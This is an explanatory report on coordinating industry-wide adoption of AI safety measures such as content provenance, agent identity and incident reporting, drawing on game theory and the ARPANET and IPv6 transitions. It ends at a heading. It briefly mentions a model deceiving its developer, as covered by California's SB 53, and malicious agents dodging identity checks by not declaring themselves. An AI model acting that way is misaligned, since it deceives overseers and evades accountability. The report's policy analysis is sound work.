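# Coordinating the Industry-Wide Adoption of New AI Safety Protocols

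## What is a synchronized transition, and which AI safety measures might need one?

A synchronized transition is a change that many independent organisations make on the same date or on a shared schedule. Much AI safety work does not need one. A developer can test its models more thoroughly and hold back those that fail, whatever its competitors do. Marking AI-generated content is different, because other companies have to preserve the mark. In a trial described in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's video generator Sora, confirmed that the file carried a signed record with the words "Created using Generative AI", and posted it to eight large social platforms. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description that they had to click to open. OpenAI's marking therefore made almost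 no difference to viewers. A year later most upload paths still stripped such records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Securities markets, banks, broadcasters, hospitals, card networks and telephone companies have had to make changes that no firm could complete alone. Their experience is useful for AI, but understanding it requires some specialized terms.

### The vocabulary of a joint change

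A *flag day* is a single date on which everyone switches from the old method to the new one. Verisign's *Do We Need An IPv6 Flag Day?* gives the example of Sweden, which moved all its road traffic from the left side to the right on 3 September 1967, after decades of debate and four years of planning. Driving is an extreme case because a gradual change would put cars travelling in opposite directions on the same side of the road.

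Most technical changes allow a *coexistence period*, during which the old and new methods both work. The *cutover* is the moment when the new method takes effect or the old one stops working. A transition can have both. For example, the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, ran its old and new communication protocols side by side for several years before the cutover on 1 January 1983.

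Some changes need neither a flag day nor a managed overlap. If a new method still works with the old one, parties can switch at different times, as Thaler (2017) points out in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, an Internet Architecture Board document. A shared date matters when the old and new methods are incompatible, or when the benefit arrives only after many others have switched. In the second case, Thaler observes, the natural incentive is to wait.

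An *industry playbook* is a shared document that lists the tasks, dependencies, milestones and tests for each type of participant. A small bank can use it to see, for example, what its software supplier must finish before the bank can start testing. A *testing window* is a scheduled period in which firms test the new method with one another before cutover. A firm can test its own systems at any time, but it can check whether a counterpart's system accepts its messages only when the counterpart is testing too. A *laggard* is a participant that is not ready at the deadline or refuses to adopt. It may be a small firm that has run out of time or a large one that sees no advantage in changing, and a measure that persuades or helps one to adopt may not work for the other.

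### Three AI measures that depend on other firms

*Content provenance* is information, attached to or embedded in a file, about what made the file, how it was made, and how it was later changed. The leading industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records users see as Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) explains that the software that creates a file writes statements about its origin, signs them cryptographically and binds them to the content, so that a later alteration breaks the match. A valid record shows who vouches for the file's history, but not whether the content is true. Makers of cameras and AI generators have to write the records, editing software has to preserve them, and platforms have to keep and display them. If any of these drops the record, everyone who receives the file afterward gets it without one.

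*Agent identity* is a checkable statement of which AI agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. An AI agent is software that uses a model to produce text and take actions, such as buying goods or changing a database. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the action. Often an outside party can verify none of this. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, which leaves gaps in accountability. Agent developers would have to supply credentials, users or their employers would have to grant permissions in a form that machines can check, and websites, shops and banks would have to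 check both. Someone would also have to keep a registry with an owner of record for each identity, a requirement that *AI Identity* (2026) takes from a specialist industry group. Credentials give no protection until websites check them, but a website that requires them before most agents have them will turn away customers.

An *incident report format* is an agreed set of fields and definitions for reporting harm or near-harm from an AI system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, offers one with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Developers and the businesses that use their models would have to record the same facts in the same terms, and regulators and public databases would have to accept them. One firm's report is useful even if no other firm adopts the format, but reports in different formats are hard to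 compare. Someone reading five reports in five formats has no good way to tell whether they describe five faults or one fault in five products.

### Reasons for moving together

Firms can have three reasons to make a change together. Their systems may have to interoperate, so that one firm's output works in another's software. A firm that moves early may take on a burden that its competitors avoid. Or one weak participant may undo the protection for everyone. These reasons apply more to some AI safety measures than to others.

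| Measure | Systems must interoperate | Early movers bear a competitive cost | One weak participant can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Yes | Yes, on limited evidence | Yes |
| Agent identity | Yes | Plausible | Yes |
| Incident report format | Yes, for comparing reports | Yes, but from disclosure more than from the format | Mostly no |

Agents need interoperation most urgently, because the check has to happen while the agent waits. South warns that vendors could each build a proprietary identity system. Every service would then need a separate integration for every vendor, and each system would have its own security weaknesses. The two dominant protocols that agents already share, the Model Context Protocol for using tools and Agent-to-Agent for collaboration, do not solve this. *AIP* (2026) finds that they define how agents communicate but not who the agents are. When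 one agent hands a task to another, nothing verifies that the first had the authority to do so.

An analyst can compare incident reports months later, but only if the records are comparable. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two leading public databases and found only six compatible fields. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

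Thaler's experience with internet protocols suggests that translation software would not fully solve that problem, because translators can often handle differences of syntax but almost never differences of meaning, and definitions of an AI incident differ in meaning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers harm that has already happened. California's law SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe before anyone comes to harm. Translation software cannot recover such a near miss if nobody recorded it.

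Thaler notes that when a change might break something for some users, competitors each have a reason to hold back because they fear losing those users to one another. A neutral body can ease this fear by getting them to make the change in the same period. Thaler credits the Internet Society with doing this for World IPv6 Launch, a coordinated push for the newer version of the internet's addressing system.

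The most direct evidence from AI concerns text watermarks, hidden patterns that let software recognise a model's writing. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents from OpenAI, which had working prototypes of a text watermark but had not released it. In an April 2023 survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't. Survey answers are only a rough guide to behaviour, and rivals were not the only concern, since 69% of the users also expected false accusations of AI use. Still, the 30% figure depends on a rival not using watermarks, and a common adoption date would remove that condition.

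Adopting a shared template for incident reports takes little effort, but a candid account of a failure may expose trade secrets or make a careful firm look worse than a silent one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that concern about intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. It also gives a counterexample from European aviation, where the law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and avoids punishing the person who reports. So a common date is only one way to reduce these risks, and it may not be the best one for incident reports. With agent identity, the competitive worry is easy to describe but harder to document. If websites start refusing declared agents, a developer whose agents declare themselves would lose business to one whose agents pass as human.

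That same loophole is a security problem. Thaler writes that when two protocols coexist, an attacker can choose the weaker one, or force its use by pretending not to understand the stronger one. Similarly, if a website accepts both identified and unidentified agents, a malicious agent can choose not to identify itself, so identification mainly constrains agents that would have behaved well anyway.

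A provenance record can be lost each time a file is passed on. Its signature exposes tampering, but C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal of the record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, recommends adding an imperceptible watermark, which can survive an upload and be used to recover the missing record. This helps when careless platforms strip the record, but it helps less against sophisticated attackers, who can remove watermarks too. It also requires further cooperation, because somebody has to run a detector. At the time of The Washington Post's trial, neither OpenAI nor Google had opened its detector to the public.

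Partial adoption may even do harm. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work on credibility warnings and reports an "implied truth effect", in which the rest of the items gain credibility when only some carry a warning, even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Those warnings concerned disputed content, so applying the result to AI labels is an inference. If it holds, a platform that labels half of its AI videos makes the other half more convincing. Even if every willing firm adopted labels, a determined deceiver could use a generator whose makers never adopted them.

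Incident reporting depends less on every firm taking part, because a firm that files nothing leaves a gap in the data without undermining anyone else's reports. The gap can still do harm, since some flaws affect many companies' models at once and, as Longpre and colleagues found, organisations that receive a report do not by default pass it on. The law does little to fill this gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that every reporting duty in its sample requires one actor to report on what it controls, so a harm visible only across several models "has no addressee".

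### Agreeing on a standard and adopting it

Companies can agree on a standard and still fail to adopt it. C2PA describes its aim as "opt-in" adoption. Its specifications define how software should build and verify a Content Credential, but not how a company should put the specifications into practice. A device with limited resources may implement only part of them. C2PA is an industry coalition, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that its standard is neither a government nor an international standard.

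The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, has described the results of this freedom. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Google both attached C2PA records, but in different versions, and Pinterest recognised OpenAI's but missed Google's. Instagram appeared to check for an older, simpler IPTC tag and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Each company could truthfully have said it was using an industry standard. The IPTC was commenting on a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, which found that the best platforms labelled only 67% of the AI-generated items posted to them. Indicator also found that Meta, a member of C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to its own generator's output.

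IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a wider running tally, found an even lower rate. By July 2026, its crawler had checked 6,845 images and found a C2PA record in 15 of them, or 0.22%. The images are not a sample of the whole web, and many may come from cameras or software that never supported the standard. But the standard was still not in general use five years after work on it began in 2021.

A schedule for adoption covers matters that even an excellent specification can leave unsettled. Thaler requires a transition plan to include a description of what is already in use and of each party's incentives, phases with criteria for moving from one to the next, a measure of success, a fallback if the change goes wrong, and a way to reach everyone affected and hear back from them. The experience of other industries is far more relevant to the schedule than to the file format or the message layout.

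The three AI measures differ in how close they are to a synchronized transition. Provenance has a specification and, in California, a legal date. According to Young and colleagues, the law requires large online platforms to detect standard provenance data from January 2027 and to retain it where technically feasible. Agent identity has several candidate specifications but no settled choice among them. Any government can use the OECD's incident framework, but it allows each country to tailor the format to its own laws and sets no common start date.

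## Why do firms wait for one another, and when does a common date help?

A firm that would gain from a joint change may still have a good reason not to go first. Whether a common date helps depends on that reason, as the three games below show. In each game, ten identical firms each decide whether to adopt a safety measure, and adoption costs a firm 10 in arbitrary units. The games differ only in how the benefits arise.

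### Three games with ten firms

In a *coordination game*, the value of adopting depends on how many others adopt. Suppose each of ten firms loses 10 by adopting a protocol but gains 2 for each other firm that adopts, while a firm that stays out gets nothing. An adopter breaks even if five others adopt and comes out 8 ahead if all ten do. Universal adoption is stable because a firm that dropped out would give up 8, but so is no adoption, because a firm that adopted alone would lose 10. A common date that every firm believes in can move the group from no adoption to universal adoption, and no firm then has a reason to break it. Credentials for AI agents work roughly like this, since they become more useful as more firms issue and check them.

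In a *public-good game*, each adoption gives every firm 2, whether or not that firm adopts, but the adopter gives up 10. If all ten firms adopt, each ends up with a net gain of 10. If one firm skips the date while the other nine keep it, that firm gains 18. Whatever the others do, a firm is always 8 better off not adopting. A common date doesn't change this, so it will fail without a penalty larger than 8. Publishing incident reports is somewhat similar, because a developer can learn from its rivals' failures without publishing its own.

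In a *weakest-link game*, firms benefit only if all ten adopt. Suppose the benefit is worth 20 to each firm, so that success again leaves everyone at +10, while failure leaves each adopter at −10. No firm gains by holding out, because it would lose its own benefit, but each has to trust all nine others. If each of the others independently has a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all nine are ready is only 39%, and adopting loses 2.3 on average. A firm should go ahead only if each of the others is at least 93% likely to be ready, compared with 56% in the coordination game. Content provenance comes closest to the weakest-link game because its records are easily lost.

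| Game | Each firm, if all ten adopt | A lone adopter | A lone holdout | Effect of a credible date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | +8 | −10 | 0 | Can be enough by itself |
| Public good | +10 | −8 | +18 | Fails without a penalty above 8 |
| Weakest link | +10 | −10 | 0 | Works if each firm trusts all the others |

Promises to adopt are also more credible in the coordination game than in the public-good game. In the coordination game, a firm that plans to stay out gains nothing by persuading others to adopt, so it has no reason to lie about its plans. In the public-good game, it gains 2 for every firm it persuades to adopt, so firms should discount their rivals' promises.

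### Waiting when everyone wants the change

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can stay on an old standard when a better one is available, an outcome they called *excess inertia*. If firms know one another's preferences, all prefer a complete switch, and decide one after another, the whole industry switches. The last firm will follow if all the others have moved. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it moves too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first firm, which can safely start. In the coordination game above, "none adopt" is a danger only because the firms choose at the same time or are unsure of one another's preferences.

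The result changes in the version with incomplete information, where each of two firms knows how much it would gain from switching but not how much the other would. Each can switch early or late. A firm that strongly favours the change switches early, without knowing whether the other will follow, and a firm that strongly opposes it never switches. A firm in between waits, and switches only if the other has gone first. If both firms mildly favour the change, both wait, and they keep the old standard even though both would prefer the new one.

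Two firms that both favour the change can solve that problem by telling each other so, even without committing themselves, and then switching together. But talking can hurt when their preferences differ. Suppose one firm is fairly keen, while the other mildly opposes the change but would rather follow than stay on the old standard alone. If they don't talk, the keen firm may gamble on switching, and the other will follow. If they do talk, the keen firm learns of the opposition, thinks the other is less likely to follow, and may stay put. Talking has then prevented a worthwhile change if the keen firm would have gained more than the other lost.

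*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared standards committees, in which firms negotiate before making irrevocable choices, with a market in which one firm moves first and the others follow. Committees were slower but coordinated more often. A mixture, in which firms negotiate but can also move on their own, did better still.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) studies situations where each player has slightly different information about the payoffs. In a broad class of these games, players act as if every possible share of adopters among the others were equally likely. In the coordination game, a firm would therefore expect an average of 4.5 of the other nine to adopt. Its expected gain of 9 is less than its cost of 10, so it waits, even though universal adoption would have left it 8 ahead. Cutting the cost by slightly more than 1 would reverse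 the decision. Adoption is much harder to achieve in the weakest-link game, where the same assumption gives a one-in-ten chance that all nine others adopt. The benefit would have to exceed 100, rather than 20, before a firm adopted.

A public date can change these expectations. Morris and Shin point out that people learn from public news what others are likely to believe, as well as the news itself. Sending ten firms the same date in private letters would have less effect than announcing it publicly, because no firm could be sure that the other nine had received a letter.

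Laboratory evidence supports the pessimistic view of weakest-link games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. In the experiments that *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reviews, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. In Weber's version, everyone earns 90 cents if all pick 7. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents, and picking 1 guarantees 30 cents. In the original experiments, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7, but all seven groups of 14 to 16 people fell to 1. The players could not talk to one another, which made coordination harder than in an industry with a standards body, but Weber notes that large groups have trouble coordinating even when they can talk.

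### How one missing firm can stop a cascade

Real firms differ, which can get a change started. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Its main example is a crowd of 100 potential rioters with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

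Ten firms with thresholds from 0 to 9 would all adopt in the same way. If one firm's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first firm still adopts, but every other firm is waiting for at least two adopters, so adoption stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Someone who saw one adopter in ten would probably conclude that the industry opposed the measure, a mistake Granovetter warns against. A small subsidy to the right firm would lead all the others to adopt.

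Such gaps can easily arise by chance. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter, although they all come from the same population. In another example, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

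In a cascade, each firm moves only after it sees enough others move. Private commitments can let firms move together without waiting to see this. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) shows how, using an open letter that criticises an employer. One person has already signed. Four supporters will sign only if the letter carries at least two, three, five and five names respectively, counting their own. Public signing stops at three names, because either of the last two supporters would bring the total only to four. If an intermediary collects both of their signatures in private and publishes them together, the letter reaches five names and neither person is exposed. A further supporter who needs six names can then sign in public, so only the two signatures that were holding up the letter have to be collected privately.

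Cashman's signatories fear retaliation, while a firm is more likely to fear losing customers. But the structure is the same, and in both cases the intermediary might leak the names.

### Promises that bind only if others sign

An *assurance contract* is a promise that takes effect only once enough others have made it. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with a town that needs a flood dike. Some residents don't help because they fear wasting their effort on a dike that nobody will finish. Others, the free riders, expect it to be built without them. If work starts only when enough people have signed up, nobody's effort is wasted. Dealing with the free riders requires a stricter rule, that work starts only if everybody signs.

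The strict rule, which requires all ten firms to sign, changes the incentives in the public-good game. A firm that refuses no longer gets 18, because its refusal cancels the deal and leaves it with 0. If it signs and the others do too, it gets 10. A looser rule lets the deal survive a refusal but brings back free-riding. If the contract needs only eight signatures, eight signers get 6 each and the two firms outside get 16 each. There are 45 possible groups of eight, and every firm would rather be outside whichever one forms. Requiring all ten signatures avoids this problem but lets any one firm block the deal.

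Even the strict contract can fail if firms expect it to. A firm that expects someone else to refuse has no reason to sign, and if all ten think this way, nobody does. Tabarrok's variant, the *dominant assurance contract*, fixes this by having the sponsor pay every signer if the contract fails. Suppose the payment is 1. If some other firm refuses, a signer gets 1 and a refuser gets 0. If the other nine all sign, a signer gets 10 and a refuser still gets 0. Signing is better whatever a firm expects the others to do, so every firm signs and the sponsor pays nothing.

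That result requires an enforceable contract and a sponsor who knows roughly how much each participant values the measure. When Tabarrok drops the second assumption and spreads the values evenly between zero and a maximum, the sponsor's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time in a large group.

The mechanism has worked well in laboratory experiments. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, found that campaigns were more likely to succeed when only early contributors were promised a bonus if the campaign failed. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment in which asset owners chose whether to join a sale that needed several sellers. In the second half of the sessions, groups with the bonus made 35% more sales and met the threshold nearly twice as often. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance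 contracts* is more sceptical about using the mechanism to raise large sums, because a sponsor can rarely identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Ten well-known firms are easier to assess than a crowd of donors, though they may hide what a measure is worth to them.

Firms could also impose the penalty on themselves. In *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), players agree beforehand to forfeit slightly more than they could gain by defecting, and signing is each player's best choice whatever the others do. In the ten-firm public-good game, a forfeit of 9 is enough because it cuts a lone holdout's payoff from 18 to 9, below the 10 it would get by adopting. Somebody has to hold the money and judge whether each firm has really adopted; otherwise, an AI developer's pledge to act if its rivals do is only a statement of intent.

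### The case against moving together

Every mechanism so far assumes that the measure is worth adopting. If it isn't, simultaneous adoption makes it hard to leave. Once all ten firms in the coordination game have adopted, a firm that switches alone to something better loses another 10, plus the 18 it was getting from the others. A firm that adopted the first standard alone risked only 10. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators of new technologies plan by default to update their rules as they learn. For a shared standard, that would mean setting a review date along with the adoption date.

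Simultaneous adoption also prevents firms from learning from earlier adopters. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the spread of a technology whose dangers society discovers over time. In this model, the best path is gradual, and adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up. But the model concerns risky technologies such as generative AI, whereas delaying a safeguard leaves people exposed to the harm it would have prevented. The argument for going slowly therefore applies to a safeguard only to the extent that it might itself be faulty, for example a detector that wrongly labels human work as AI-generated.

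The third danger is that a fault hits everyone at once. This happened on 5 December 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare was releasing a security fix gradually when its engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They switched the tool off through a different system, which reaches every server within seconds, and this set off a hidden bug. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026) reports that an earlier outage, on 18 November, disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. The company's response, named "Fail Small", included more controlled rollouts.

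Cloudflare could undo its own change, but ten independent firms would have to agree to reverse theirs, and some might be unable to. Firms that each write their own software are unlikely to share a bug, though. The risk is greatest when they all rely on one supplier or one piece of shared code.

### When staggered adoption is better

When a compatible change brings immediate benefits, a common date adds little except the risk that the change fails at every firm at once. Staggered adoption also makes sense when the measure is untested and mistakes would be hard to reverse.

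In many cases, some firms should adopt on a common date and others can follow later. In the coordination game, seven firms that adopt together gain 2 each even if nobody joins them. The eighth firm then gains 4 by joining, the ninth gains 6 and the tenth gains 8. Only the first seven need a common date, and the other three can wait and learn from them. World IPv6 Launch was somewhat similar, in that willing firms started together while the old protocol kept running.

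Weber's experiments suggest that even weakest-link groups can grow in this way. He started with pairs and added people slowly, building up to groups of 12. All five comparison groups that began with 12 members fell to the lowest choice. Of nine groups whose newcomers had seen the earlier results, five held a minimum of 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those reached the best possible outcome. All three groups whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results collapsed before they reached full size. In a separate experiment, Weber let four participants decide how fast to grow their groups. All four went too fast at first, but two started again more slowly and succeeded.

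However, Weber's pairs could earn the full payoff from the first round, whereas nine adopters in the ten-firm weakest-link game get nothing until the tenth joins. Staged adoption helps in that game only if a smaller group of firms can complete the chain among themselves, as a camera maker, an editing-software company and a newspaper could with provenance records.

In the public-good game, a founding group cannot rely on others to follow. If six firms bind themselves to adopt, they gain 2 each, while the four outside gain 12 each without adopting. Any one of those four would be 8 worse off if it joined.

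## Should everyone switch on one day, or should old and new run side by side?

Firms that agree to adopt a new protocol together still have to decide what to do with the old one. They can all switch it off on the same day or keep it running while the new one spreads. Engineers have tried both approaches, on the internet and on its predecessor.

### The ARPANET's cutover

The ARPANET linked computers, called hosts, at American universities, companies and military sites. The hosts exchanged data using a protocol called NCP, which worked only within that network. Its replacement, TCP/IP, could also carry data between networks, but a host that had only NCP could not communicate directly with one that had only TCP/IP.

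Major Haughney of the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, warned users in July 1980 that the new protocols would replace NCP within three years (Haughney, 1980, *ARPANET Newsletter*). *30th Anniversary of TCP/IP* (Cerf, 2013) quotes a message from Elizabeth Feinler of the network's information centre, who recalls that Haughney had picked the switchover date, 1 January 1983, "out of a hat". Nobody had considered that most of the work would fall to universities, which would be on holiday.

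The plan allowed for a gradual move before the cutover date. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP transition plan*, told every organisation to start work on TCP/IP by January 1982 and scheduled the last conversion for November, leaving some slack. New hosts were to use only TCP/IP, so that the old protocol would stop spreading. Until the cutover, some hosts with both protocols would relay mail, files and remote logins between hosts with only one. Such a relay is a *converter*, a service that translates between the old and new methods for participants that have not switched. Swift, the bank messaging network, later ran a converter too.

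Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, since every pair would need a relay to communicate. In January 1982, with 178 NCP-only hosts and 2 TCP-only hosts, the load would be 356. It would peak in September at 85 × 45, or 3,825, and reach zero at the end of December. If the 200 original hosts had been half NCP-only and half TCP-only, the load would have been 10,000. Postel called the numbers "rather speculative", but they illustrate why the burden of a coexistence period is greatest in the middle, and why it helps so much if most participants can run both methods.

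Postel projected 250 hosts by the cutover. The official table of late January 1983 listed 200 addresses on the ARPANET itself, according to BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority*, and one machine could have several addresses.

All traffic between hosts passed through the network's switching computers, which the agency used to enforce the change. They were to reject NCP messages for four hours on 1 October 1982. The newsletter Haughney had started then announced longer rehearsals, of 24 hours on 15 November and 48 hours on 13 and 14 December. Cerf (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, recalls only two such shutdowns, "to show we could do it". The shutdowns temporarily disconnected sites that had done nothing and let those that thought they were ready find out whether their mail still depended on NCP.

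The rehearsals did not make everyone ready. On 23 December, a Carnegie Mellon University notice, preserved in self-issued.info's *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982), described the conversion as "far from complete" and listed only five sites with which the university had reasonably stable communication. The January date still held, as Muuss (1982) had told programmers it would earlier that month, calling it "rock solid".

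The agency did allow exceptions. A site had to explain why it needed one, give a schedule for converting, and list the hosts it had to reach. As of 13 January, the agency was still permitting NCP at 44 addresses, including the information centre's own computer, which had been sending out the warnings. Of the 44, 25 had to convert by 1 February. The latest dates were in May, and one entry had no date.

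Partridge (2020), in *Question*, quotes Andrew Malis, who wrote the filter that blocked NCP, the old protocol. Malis spent New Year's Day switching NCP off host by host, answering calls from unhappy site managers, and switching it back on for sites that got approval.

Sites had widely varying experiences of the ARPANET's 1983 cutover to TCP/IP. Braden, in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, remembers it as "pretty much a non-event" for UCLA's central computer, which had run both protocols for years. At another Californian site, the operations manager worked around the clock for several days to fix bugs. BTW Media recounts a test a month after the cutover in which 115 of the 200 ARPANET addresses accepted a remote login over TCP/IP. Another 40 were dead, though some of those machines may have been off. McKenzie (2020), in *Question*, dates the end of the conversion to June 1983.

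The best-known flag day in computing had a coexistence period before it and several months of exceptions after it. It worked because one agency controlled every switching computer and could cut off any site that refused. The network was also small enough for the agency to deal with each late site individually, and Malis could reverse the change for one host without reversing it for the rest. The agency could require TCP/IP only because the software already existed. Cerf had spent several years getting it written for as many operating systems as possible before pressing for a mandatory date.

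### IPv6 and the one-day trial

The addressing system that the ARPANET adopted in 1983, now called IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. In 1995, engineers published a replacement, IPv6, that allows vastly more. The two are incompatible, so the internet faced the same problem the ARPANET had, but this time nobody could switch the old protocol off.

The first plan for moving from IPv4 to IPv6 assumed that all hosts would come to run both versions and that IPv4 would then disappear. Thaler explains that this didn't happen because everyone already had IPv4, so a website or internet provider gained almost nothing by adding IPv6. Engineers also found ways to stretch the supply of old addresses, such as letting many devices share one, which further weakened the case for changing. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support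 IPv6, but few of these measures had much effect.

Website operators also had a reason not to adopt IPv6 first. Some users had faulty IPv6 connections but had no reason to notice until a website offered IPv6 and their browsers tried to use it. If one user in 1,000 had such a fault, a site with 100 million users that added IPv6 before its competitors would cause trouble for 100,000 people, who would find that the competitors' sites still worked.

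The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, got competitors to take this risk on the same day. It announced the trial in January 2011 with Facebook, Google, Yahoo and two companies that deliver other firms' web content, according to *World IPv6 Day*, an encyclopedia article. For 24 hours on 8 June, participants would offer their sites over both IPv4 and IPv6, then return to IPv4 alone. A user with a faulty connection would have trouble with Google, Facebook and Yahoo at once, and so would have more reason to blame the connection than to change search engine.

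Google could have proposed the same date, but Yahoo would then have had to trust a rival to keep it. The Internet Society had no competing website, so none of the companies had to worry about its motives. Thaler attributes the success of the trial and its sequel partly to the organisers announcing their measurements and fallback plans in advance.

Aben's *World IPv6 Day* (2011) counted more than 1,000 participating sites, while Capacity Media's *World IPv6 Day* counted fewer than 400 participants, perhaps because one organisation could enter several sites. During the day, eWeek's *Happy World IPv6 Day* reported that over 90% of participants were reachable over IPv6. UNH-IOL, a university testing laboratory, reported no major problems in its *World IPv6 Day* (2011). Most participants then switched IPv6 off, as planned, which disappointed Capacity Media. RIPE Labs' *Measuring World IPv6 Day*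 followed a selection of the sites and found many still running both protocols afterward.

A year later, on 6 June 2012, the Internet Society held World IPv6 Launch, and this time participants were to leave IPv6 on permanently. Large internet providers had to enable it for at least 1% of their users. The target was modest, but it gave equipment makers a deadline for making their products work.

IPv6 then spread slowly. Its share of Google's traffic passed 5% in December 2014 (York, *Google's IPv6 Traffic Hits 5% Globally*, 2014). In April 2026, about half of Google's users reached it over IPv6 (APNIC, *Google hits 50% IPv6*, 2026). At that pace, about four percentage points a year, the other half would take roughly another 12 years. APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gets a lower worldwide figure of 42% because it weights each economy by its estimated number of internet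 users.

IPv6's share of all internet traffic is harder to establish. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, points out that it is only about 10% at a large exchange in Seattle where networks pass traffic to one another. But exchanges miss a lot of traffic, because big content companies, which have adopted IPv6, keep copies of popular videos and updates close to users. Jordi Palet notes in a comment on APNIC's article that a file downloaded by thousands of people may therefore cross an exchange only once. IPv4 is still in general use more than 30 years after its replacement appeared, and it has no end date.

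### Six parts of a transition plan

Thaler's document, known as RFC 8170, uses cases like these to work out what a transition plan should contain.

A plan should begin with what people already use, including equipment that doesn't follow the specification. Thaler's warning example is Explicit Congestion Notification, a way for network equipment to signal that a link is overloaded. When engineers first deployed it in the early 2000s, the signal crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to remove it or block the traffic that carried it. Adoption recovered only after Linux and Windows servers began to accept the signal when another computer proposed it, without proposing it themselves. This carried almost no risk, and support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014 without a common switch-on date.

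The plan also has to explain why each party would take part, and Thaler warns that wishful thinking often spoils this analysis. Some early supporters of IPv6 exaggerated its security benefits and predicted that IPv4 addresses would run out years sooner than they did. This led some people to distrust the protocol itself.

A transition plan also sets out phases, such as a pilot, coexistence and removal, with a criterion for moving from one to the next. The criterion can be a date, like the one on which the United States ended analogue television, or a level of use below which the old method can be removed. Thaler prefers measurable criteria for the internet, where nobody can impose a timetable on everyone. But a criterion needs a *measure of success*, and the choice of measure can change when a phase ends. A rule to retire IPv4 once IPv6 reached half of use would already have taken effect by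 Google's count, but would be far from taking effect at the Seattle exchange.

A *contingency plan* can be as simple as going back to the old method, as World IPv6 Day's participants had arranged to do. It is a small burden if nothing goes wrong, and some participants decided on the day that they didn't need it. The last part is communication. Planners have to reach people who never read technical standards, and hear their objections. If Haughney had asked the universities about 1 January, they could have pointed out the holiday.

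### The costs of running both

While the old and new methods run side by side, staff have to maintain and test both, and somebody has to run the converters. Thaler notes that a longer overlap can also let more people adopt the old method, which makes its eventual removal more painful. Postel addressed this problem directly on the ARPANET with a rule that new hosts should use only TCP/IP. Nobody could impose such a rule for IPv6, so people kept adding new networks and devices that depended on IPv4.

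Running both protocols side by side also weakens security, since an attacker can pretend not to understand the stronger one. This *downgrade attack* works because the other computer cannot tell the attacker from an honest user with old equipment. Cryptographic checks can reveal when an outsider has tampered with two computers' choice of protocol, but they don't help when the attacker is one of the two parties. The only complete defence is to refuse the weaker protocol, which also shuts out the honest users who still need it. A converter is also an attractive target, because traffic from many users passes through it.

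### DNS Flag Day

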